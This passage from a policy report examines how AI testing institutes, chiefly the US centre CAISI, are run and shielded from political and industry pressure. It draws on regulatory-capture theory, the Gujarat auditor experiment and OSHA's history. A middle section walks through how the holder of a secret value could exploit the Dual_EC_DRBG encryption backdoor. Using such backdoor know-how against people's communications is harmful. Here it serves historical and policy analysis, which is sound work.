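| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

To get a single score for each model, the centre assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ, through the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The centre gave equal weight to five domains, including cybersecurity and software engineering. An evaluator who cared only about science and mathematics would have found DeepSeek roughly level with Opus 4.6, so the "eight months" figure depends partly on which abilities the evaluator thinks matter.

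But the centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of them. The centre also reported a result that Lutnick would not have wanted: V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025 it had found an American model cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the staff simply produce the numbers their superiors want.

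The 2026 report had no section on censorship, though the Action Plan had asked for that work. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether the test was dropped for sound technical reasons or because someone found the subject inconvenient during talks with China.

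### The halt in publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, then replaced him within days. An official told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In May the department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, again without explanation.

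On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route for testing. Under it, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. They would also decide which models counted as "covered", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

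A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House didn't give the newspaper a reason for the pause, saying only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order had given the centre's existing work to a new group.

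There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But the UK institute has shown that an evaluator can publish success rates, costs and limitations without publishing the attack. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supports the NSA's involvement, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models through its reports. OpenAI also called for a stronger centre.

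Because of the pause, the public learned of a government finding that summer from Anthropic, the company it favoured. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking ability, and lifted them after about two weeks. Transformer reports that CAISI had tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders fought over. Mitchell recounts in *SCOOP* that during the dispute Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

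The halt wasn't complete, because on 23 July the centre and the UK institute published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The study lists its limits, including the absence of active defenders.

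One could see a pattern of publishing reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, though there are innocent explanations. Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3's weights to everyone, which made a public warning urgent, and the British institute could presumably have published its share anyway. Tests of American models also rely on confidential access. But confidentiality doesn't rule out such reports, since the centre, under its first name, published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

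The choice of comparison can also affect how a reader sees the same facts. The joint study emphasised that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading American models. In a separate analysis of two other Chinese models, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the UK institute emphasised that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk that year. Both findings can be true, but a minister could quote the first to celebrate American leadership or the second to argue for controls on open-weight models.

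### Closer to the White House

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

The centre's staff had begun to answer to people outside the department. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Cairncross was therefore reportedly helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

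The Associated Press's November report on the informal reporting line to the White House relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. In his August letter, Khanna had also asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports.

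Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The public evidence shows what was published and who was in charge. Finding out more is especially hard when the arrangement is informal, because there is no published rule about who may see a draft or ask for changes.

Supporters of the move argue that the centre needs to be near the people who make decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown this, and others told the Associated Press that being closer could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. An evaluator is also a weak safeguard if its reports, however good, change nothing. The export-control episode supports the case for the move, since CAISI had relevant results but seems to have had little say.

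Britain offers some support for them too. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer considers the British institute more influential than CAISI and notes that developers, when describing their new models, credited it and not CAISI with finding vulnerabilities. The British example shows that an institute can advise government closely and still publish its results, although British ministers have no more legal duty than American officials to let their institute publish.

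A legal guarantee of publication would therefore address the American problem more directly than moving staff back to Commerce. The freedom-of-information law is a poor substitute because it lets agencies withhold advice that officials give before a decision, although courts usually require them to release facts that can be separated from that advice. An agency can more easily withhold a memo that contains both a test result and a recommendation. In a dispute over the administration's voluntary testing framework, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

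Two of the centre's supporters in Congress, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, want to expand its role, Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They want it to lead on standards and also serve as a federal testing site. They would also open testing to universities and other outside evaluators, which would at least let the public compare the centre with other testers.

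### Opposing foreign rules

The centre has had a duty to resist foreign regulation of American AI since Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. When he announced the change, he complained about regulation imposed in the name of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

A testing body does the technical part of the job well. Governments sometimes require tests that measure nothing useful, or write rules so that only domestic products can pass. World Trade Organization rules forbid technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary, and someone has to be able to explain why a test is unnecessary. For this reason, NIST has long helped American companies with foreign standards.

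But whether a regulation is too burdensome also depends on how much a country is willing to give up for safety, and an American tester has no special insight into what Europeans should accept. The task also gives the centre a position to defend before it sees the evidence, so a foreign government has good reason to discount its favourable reports on American models, even accurate ones.

The problem extends to the host department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department because the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. But those departments also have other aims. The defence department, for example, buys AI and wants it to work as a weapon, so moving the centre there would replace one conflict with another.

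### Dual_EC_DRBG

Standards are also vulnerable when an adviser has another purpose. NIST learned this from Dual_EC_DRBG, an encryption standard it published in 2006. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on such standards. The NSA advises the government on protecting its communications, but it also breaks into other people's communications.

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG produced them from a secret internal number, s, and two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. At each step, the software multiplied P by s and took the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new s. It then multiplied Q by the new s, dropped 16 bits from the horizontal coordinate of that result and output the rest.

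The weakness lay in the relationship between the two points. Some number d always exists for which P = dQ. It is practically impossible to work out d from the points, but a person who created Q could have chosen it so as to know d. That person could then:

1. take one block of output and try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which gives a short list of candidates for the point sQ;
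2. multiply each candidate by d, which turns sQ into sP;
3. read off the horizontal coordinate, which is the next secret number;
4. check the candidates against the next few bits of output, and predict everything that follows.

The NSA supplied the points. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q came from, and a colleague on the drafting group replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair, whose private half somebody might have kept. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q. NIST published the standard anyway. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the attack would work, but NIST kept the standard for another six years.

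In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had in effect become the standard's sole editor, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST advised people to stop using it within days and removed it from its draft revision in 2014. The NSA has never admitted building in a back door, but its research director conceded in 2015 that the agency should have dropped its support once researchers found the weakness.

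NIST's scheme for validating encryption products didn't protect against the weakness, because its accredited laboratories checked whether products followed the standard, and products with the weakness did. Separating testing from standard-writing can stop a body from excusing its own mistakes, but it doesn't help much when the laboratories have to take the standard as given.

In July 2014, a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reviewed what had happened. The panel accepted that NIST would go on consulting the NSA, but wanted NIST to have enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST's revised procedures, completed in 2016, committed it to working more openly, responding to public comments and acknowledging the NSA's contributions.

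Shumow and Ferguson, who were outsiders, could find the flaw because the standard was public. The executive order of June 2026 gives the NSA a leading role in deciding, through a classified process, which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret. But if the threshold is secret too, outsiders won't be able to check it for flaws.

### Recommending one's own standard

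A voluntary standard can become compulsory through advice alone. With encryption, for example, NIST drafts and proposes a federal standard, the Commerce Secretary approves it, and federal agencies then have to follow it. NIST never orders private companies to comply, but those that want to sell to the agencies build to the standard, and many sell the same product to everyone else because it is cheaper than making two.

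The director of the American centre could do something similar under H.R. 9363. The centre would publish a standard for testing frontier models, and the director could then recommend to the National Security Council that agencies buy only models that meet it. This could be excellent advice, especially if no other standard exists. But the director would be comparing the centre's own work with the alternatives, and if the government agreed, the centre would become more important and probably better funded. The director may in good faith underestimate what the standard costs small companies, and the council would have few other experts to ask.

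Legislators can also give a standards body more power over the law than they realise. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed the latest version of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. NIST could therefore have changed what the defence required by revising a voluntary document. Federal regulators can't write rules that automatically adopt the latest version of an outside standard, because they have to name a particular edition. This keeps the legal duty under their control, but they have to amend the regulation each time they want to use a newer test.

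## How industry influence works on joined and divided bodies

Ministers can put pressure on an AI institute because they fund it and choose its director. Companies have neither of those powers, but they own the models the institute wants to test and employ most of the people who understand them. The case for dividing testing, standards and advice to limit companies' influence depends partly on how they influence each function, and partly on how many bodies they would have to win over to get what they want.

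### Money, information and outlook

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He treated regulation as something an industry can acquire for its own benefit. A government can keep newcomers out of a trade or hold prices up, which is worth a lot to existing firms. Those firms can give politicians votes and money in return, while each customer loses too little to bother organising against them. One of Stigler's examples was occupational licensing, which members of a profession can use to limit competition.

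Money can influence an AI institute through its staff's career prospects. A tester who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason not to embarrass it, even if nobody has mentioned a job. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most testers can guess who might hire them next. Money affects standards more directly, because a large company can pay several employees to attend committee meetings for years and a small charity can't. A company can also bypass the institute's advice by donating to the politicians who receive it.

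Companies also have influence because they know more than the officials do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the big technology companies, which have their own interests. An evaluator may need the developer to explain which tools bring out a model's abilities. If the developer leaves one out, the test will understate the danger even if no one falsifies a result. People writing a standard often start from the companies' own procedures because few others exist. An adviser who wants to know what a rule would cost has to ask the companies that would pay for it.

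Industry can capture a regulator without anyone acting in bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know much more than they do. It adds that AI threatens the incomes of established groups in healthcare, education, law and the media. Those groups would have reason to press a regulator for restrictions, so capture could make the rules too strict as well as too weak.

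A shared outlook is harder to detect, because everyone involved can be sincere. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes how regulators and companies draw on the same pool of qualified people, which can lead to groupthink about the risks. A testing team might never look for a danger the whole field considers far-fetched. The people writing a standard may mistake the companies' usual practice for good practice, and an adviser may dismiss an unfamiliar proposal as unserious.

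Dividing the functions wouldn't do much to change staff outlook if all three bodies hired from the same few companies and universities. It could also increase dependence on industry information. Without the colleagues a joined institute would provide, an adviser in a separate body may have nobody except the company to ask whether its claims are true. Separation looks more useful against the pressure that comes from needing access to models, since only the testers need that access.

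### Access that a company can withdraw

Suppose an institute finds that a developer's safeguards fail far more often than the company has said. No law obliges the developer to hand over its next model. The institute's director expects to test four more of the developer's models and thinks there is a 25% chance that a blunt report would end the institute's access to all of them, so publishing it would mean one fewer test on average. She might reasonably soften the report so that the institute can still examine a more dangerous model next year. But the same reasoning will apply next year, when access to the model after that will seem even more important.

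The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen. It can also influence the work before any report exists, by deciding how long the testers have access to the model, how much they learn about its training and whether the developer sees a draft.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what private evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. Developers have reportedly restricted access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, but disputes over publishing findings have already begun. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill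 of a few companies. Their description could still be accurate, but they work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from better terms for evaluators.

A government institute has a stronger position than a private firm. Developers want its endorsement, as Anthropic showed in the summer when it publicised the American centre's favourable view of its safeguards. A company that shut out a government tester would also attract attention, and perhaps a law making access compulsory. Published reports make it hard to tell how well these advantages offset industry influence. The UK institute's December results were alarming, for example, but they matched the rating OpenAI had already given its own models, so they are little evidence of what the institute would do if it disagreed with a developer.

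In a joined body, the need for access to companies' models can affect all three functions. If staff write a strict threshold or recommend a tough law, companies may become less willing to give their testing colleagues access. A separate standards body would have no access to lose, and a separate adviser could more comfortably recommend compulsory testing. But both would still rely on the testers' reports, so if the testers had softened a finding, the standard and the advice would be based on the softened version. A legal right to test, such as the European Commission's, deals with the problem more directly, whether the functions are joined or divided.

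### What researchers have found about AI companies

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed early study of these routes in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the US, the EU and the UK. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

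| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or promoting those who agree | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
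| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking engagements | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Several of these channels affect testing and standards as much as legislation. Interviewees thought companies set the agenda partly by publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. They also said companies choose the measures others use to judge a system's safety. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. The only interviewee who raised obstruction, an employee of an EU think tank, suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the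 work of AI standards bodies.

Experts disagreed about how much it mattered that staff move between government and industry. Some saw little problem in early 2024 but expected one once governments began to enforce rules, because companies would then want to hire the people who wrote them. Companies can also pay for technical posts inside government. A former staffer said that such expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, which could mean that the experts prevent bad laws or that they weaken good ones.

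Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, most of their interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most of those who worried about capture expected rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. The worry about weak rules is almost the opposite of Stigler's account, in which established firms seek regulation to keep rivals out.

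The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much influence passed through it. The sample is small, and the institutes were only a few months old at the time. None of the experts thought companies were trying to influence how governments designed their oversight institutions, so the study offers little direct evidence about whether a joined or a divided body would better resist industry influence.

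Later research has used documents instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence that a method exists but can't show how often companies use it, because journalists don't see most meetings.

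Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American AI rules and official requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies that were overwhelming officials with technical material would be expected to cite more of it than others, so Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let industry control the information officials receive.

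That suggests an institute that publishes a draft standard and invites comments from everyone will receive a good deal of information that developers didn't supply, which is mildly reassuring about open consultation. It doesn't cover private meetings or the terms of access to a model, and a company with few citations may still persuade officials by describing its own unpublished experience.

### Why two regulators can be harder to corrupt

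*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses an economic model to study whether dividing a regulator protects it from industry influence. In the model, a government relies on regulators to find out what a company knows about itself, such as how cheaply it could provide a service. Each regulator may discover part of this information, and can then report it or hide it in return for a bribe, which in practice might be a future job.

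A single regulator who holds all the evidence knows what silence is worth to the company and can demand a bribe of that amount. When two regulators each hold part of the evidence, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows how much the company still has to lose. A regulator who asks for too much may get nothing, so each has to ask for less to be sure the company will always accept. The government can then keep both honest with smaller rewards.

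In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont (2000) analyses a related case where both regulators look for evidence of the same fact. In an invented AI example, a developer would gain £10 million by hiding a dangerous ability, and two independent tests each have an 80% chance of proving that the model has it.

If one office runs both tests, it will find proof 96% of the time and can then sell its silence to the developer for up to £10 million. The government has to offer an equal reward for reporting the proof, at an average cost of £9.6 million. If two offices run one test each, an office that finds proof knows there is an 80% chance that the other has found it too and will report it, which would make its own silence worthless to the developer. A corrupt deal is therefore worth only 20% of £10 million on average, so a reward of £2 million is enough. The expected cost of rewarding both offices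 is 2 × 0.8 × £2 million, or £3.2 million.

No government pays its testers such sums, but the reasoning also applies to milder temptations. An official has less reason to withhold an awkward result if another body will probably publish it.

The result holds only if the two offices do not coordinate. If each office learned what the other had found before deciding whether to make a deal, the saving in Laffont's version would disappear. He considers this the main weakness of all such arguments, since officials who can collude with a company can also collude with each other. Bodies that supervise one another are especially vulnerable to this because they can easily exchange favours.

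His version also requires that both offices can find the same thing, because the whole saving comes from the 64% of cases in which both tests succeed. It assumes that a regulator can hide proof but can't affect the chance of finding it, whereas an AI tester can avoid an awkward result by not trying very hard. The government in the model also wants the truth and will pay for it, but a minister who would rather not know, as critics suspect in the case of the American centre, won't reward anyone for finding out.

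These conditions make the theory a better argument for having two evaluators than for separating evaluation from standards. A standards body doesn't normally hold secret evidence about a particular company, and an adviser knows mainly what the evaluator passes on. The British and American institutes come closer to the model when they both test the same system, as they did with Kimi K3. *Both eyes open* makes a similar case for having many private regulators with overlapping responsibilities, but it doesn't model capture.

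*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) also found it useful to separate the officials who inspect a company before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. A company that bribes an inspector risks having a separate investigator expose both its carelessness and the bribe. If one agency does both jobs, bribes are easier to arrange because the company can spread the payments over a long relationship. For AI, this would mean that the institute that tested a model before release should not lead the inquiry if the model later caused serious harm.

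Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1993 model is an argument against division. It shows that total bribery can rise when several officials control the same firm and each demands a separate bribe. Hiriart and colleagues reply that the model treats the money at stake as fixed and ignores what a government might do in response. Their reply is fair if the government can redesign its officials' incentives, but less so if it only creates another office.

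### Giving opposed tasks to different people

In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for dividing work, one that doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. In Laffont's summary of their model, an investigator can look for evidence in favour of project A or project B. The government chooses a project if the investigator finds evidence for that one alone, and does nothing if the investigator finds evidence for both or neither. The government can't observe how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the decision.

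Suppose an investigator has found evidence for project A and will receive £10,000 if the government chooses it. If a further search has a 50% chance of finding evidence for B, continuing would cut the expected reward to £5,000 and take extra work, so the investigator stops. The government can solve this by paying two people to argue for one project each, much as a court hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Each also has a reason to withhold anything that helps the other side, so someone neutral still has to hear them both.

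Evaluation, standards and advice aren't opposed in this way, and a good tester has no reason to want the standard-writer to fail. The argument applies better within evaluation, where one team could try to make a model cause harm while another gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It is also a reason not to have the American centre both test American models and oppose foreign rules on them. Laffont adds that dividing tasks makes coordination harder, and that only evidence from practice can show whether the better incentives outweigh that difficulty.

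### How many bodies a company has to capture

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of bodies can matter in either direction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a 20% chance of capturing any one body, and that capturing one makes it no more likely to capture another.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure if the company must capture every body | Chance of failure if capturing any one is enough |
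|---|---|---|
| One joined body | 20% | 20% |
| Two bodies | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |
| Three bodies | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 49% |

The right-hand column fits better than the middle one if a government acts only after a test has found a danger, a standard has classed it as unacceptable and an adviser has recommended action. A company that wants to prevent action then needs only a soft test, a lax threshold or an adviser who tells the minister to wait, so dividing a joined body into three would raise the chance of failure from 20% to 49%. People who favour separation often have the middle column in mind.

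Separation could still be worthwhile if it made each body much harder to capture. With three bodies, the company's chance of capturing each would have to fall from 20% to about 7% to match the joined body. A standards body that doesn't need access to models might be that hard to capture. But three small bodies might have less expertise than one large one and depend more on what companies tell them. Laffont mentions an argument that specialised regulators are easier to corrupt.

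The middle column applies to a company that wants the government to act. If one of Stigler's established firms wanted a rule that would shut out its rivals, it would need the test, the standard and the advice all to support that rule. The column would also apply under a licensing law if a company had to persuade several separate bodies before it could sell a model. Dividing the functions can therefore make capture easier in today's voluntary systems, where a company can sell a model unless the government acts, but harder under a licensing law that requires approval first.

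Requiring several approvals also blocks more safe models. Suppose two bodies each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 20% of safe ones, and err independently. If both must approve, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but so do only 64% of safe ones. If one approval is enough, 36% of dangerous models and 96% of safe ones get through. Using a formula from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, Laffont shows that requiring both approvals is better when bad approvals are common or very harmful.

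For example, suppose 10% of models are dangerous and each safe release brings £1 billion in benefits. If a dangerous release does £20 billion of harm, requiring both approvals yields an average gain of £496 million per model submitted, compared with £144 million if one is enough. If the harm is only £5 billion, requiring both yields £556 million, compared with £684 million if one is enough. Laffont thinks cases such as threats to public health or security justify the stricter rule.

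In a voluntary system, a second evaluator would help a little. If a company had to capture both evaluators to suppress a finding, while the standards body and the adviser remained single, the chance of failure would fall from 49% to 39%. Duplicating all three functions would lower it to about 12%, but that would take six bodies, and few countries have enough experts for one. An easier option is to let the evaluator publish its findings, so that an adviser can't quietly keep them from Parliament, though publication doesn't correct a test that was too lenient.

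The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the same few companies supply both bodies with models, information and many of their recruits. Suppose half of each body's 20% risk of capture came from a shared cause that captured both at once. The company would then capture both bodies 11% of the time instead of 4%, and at least one 29% of the time instead of 36%. Common influences therefore reduce both the benefit and the harm of dividing the functions.

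### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how evaluators respond to the companies they check comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit cost more than that at most factories, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

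For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

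Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so changing the incentives improved reporting without requiring different auditors.

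Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the improvement. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could cut off a factory's electricity, so owners had good reason to care about an accurate report. An equally accurate report on an AI model might change less in a country where it could not lead to a penalty.

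This is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own evaluator, and it supports proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund. Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment alone, because they introduced the changes together. Their less direct evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, the higher pay might have gone to auditors who still took bribes, and without random assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to please their clients even with back-checks.

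Taxpayers already fund most AI institutes, so the lesson for them is mainly about access. A developer that can turn away a tester has much the same hold over that tester as a factory has over an auditor it can replace. Back-checks would be possible for AI, and in one respect easier, because a second team can run the same version of a model, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But the second team would need access too. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, yet more than a quarter of those in the study submitted none in the first year, in some cases because they had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them.

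The regulator continued to certify the auditors, receive their reports and punish the factories throughout the experiment, so the experiment didn't test separating those functions. But several functions were already separate before it began. National law set minimum pollution standards, private firms did the testing and the state regulator enforced the rules. That division hadn't produced honest readings while the factories could choose and pay the firms that took them.

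## What happened when other agencies were split

Nobody splits government agencies at random, the way the researchers in Gujarat chose factories. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, and in most of them the split followed a disaster or years of complaints. In the case closest to AI oversight, Congress divided the work before any agency existed to do it.

### Workplace safety in the United States

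In 1970 members of Congress who wanted a federal law on workplace safety disagreed about how much power to give the Secretary of Labor. Some feared that a secretary who wrote the rules, enforced them and judged disputes would treat employers unfairly. The House voted to have an independent board write the rules. The Senate wanted the secretary to both write and enforce them, so that the official who wrote the rules would find out whether they worked and Congress would know whom to hold responsible.

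The Senate won on that point, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act still divided the work among three bodies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, writes and enforces standards. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, does research and recommends standards to OSHA. The three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears employers' appeals. Having a separate commission goes further than section 554(d), which would have required only different staff. In AI terms, NIOSH combines evaluation with advice, and another body decides on the standard. NIOSH also has a legal right of access to workplaces, while most AI institutes have no comparable right.

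OSHA has often been slow to take NIOSH's advice. Silica, a mineral dust that workers breathe in when they cut stone or concrete, can cause cancer and silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and OSHA asked for public comments on the idea the same year. It adopted the limit in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018). For the 42 years between, OSHA allowed the equivalent of about 100 micrograms of quartz, a common form of silica, in factories and 250 on construction sites. It estimated that the new limit would prevent 642 deaths a year. Industry groups doubted this, pointing out that recorded deaths from silicosis had fallen by nearly 90% since 1968.

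Silica is an extreme case, but OSHA describes many of its own limits as "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". Most date from shortly after 1970, and since then it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances. It now publishes NIOSH's recommended limits beside its legal ones and suggests that employers consider following NIOSH's.

OSHA's limit can differ from NIOSH's even when OSHA takes the advice seriously, because OSHA has to prove more. NIOSH mainly has to work out what protects health. OSHA also has to show that the existing risk is significant, and that each affected industry has the technology to meet the limit and can afford to. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by lowering the limits for 212 substances at once, but a federal court struck down the whole update in 1992 because OSHA hadn't justified each limit separately. The court would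 have required the same justification if NIOSH's scientists had worked for OSHA.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked into the delays. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 major standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010, which took 93 months on average. Officials and outside experts mostly blamed growing procedural requirements, changing political priorities and unusually strict court review. They also thought OSHA made too little use of NIOSH. For instance, the two agencies each did their own risk assessment of hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes cancer. OSHA officials estimated that working together on such assessments could save several months per standard. That would be a useful saving, but a small share of the 93-month average.

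Deadlines seem to have made more difference. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. However, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of them.

The agency that regulates mines is a useful comparison with OSHA because it also gets its research from NIOSH. Between 1987 and 2012 it issued five emergency standards, while OSHA issued none. GAO found the mine regulator better informed than OSHA because its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and NIOSH has a research group devoted to mining. Since 1977 the mine regulator has also had to act on a formal NIOSH recommendation within 60 days or publish its reasons for not doing so, a duty that OSHA doesn't have. That duty doesn't force the regulator to accept the advice, and it did not adopt NIOSH's silica limit until 2024. A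 federal court put the rule on hold the following year.

Separation did keep NIOSH's advice visible. If OSHA's own scientists had proposed a limit of 50 micrograms in an internal memo in 1974, their superiors might have changed the number or filed the memo away. Because NIOSH published it, unions, doctors and careful employers could use it for four decades, and anyone could see how far the legal limit lagged behind. But a separate adviser can lose its staff while the regulator carries on. In April 2025 the health department moved to lay off around 900 of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, though it later reversed many of the cuts.

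### The quarrel over who interprets the rules

When Congress split rule-writing from judging in workplace safety, it didn't settle which body should decide what a rule meant. An OSHA inspector found that 28 workers at CF&I Steel had respirators that fitted too loosely to keep out cancer-causing fumes from the company's coke ovens. OSHA fined the company $10,000 for breaking a rule that required it to "institute a respiratory protection program". The separate review commission, which judged such disputes, cancelled the fine. It decided that the rule only required the company to train workers to use respirators, because a different rule required a proper fit. The inspector admitted that he might have cited the wrong rule.

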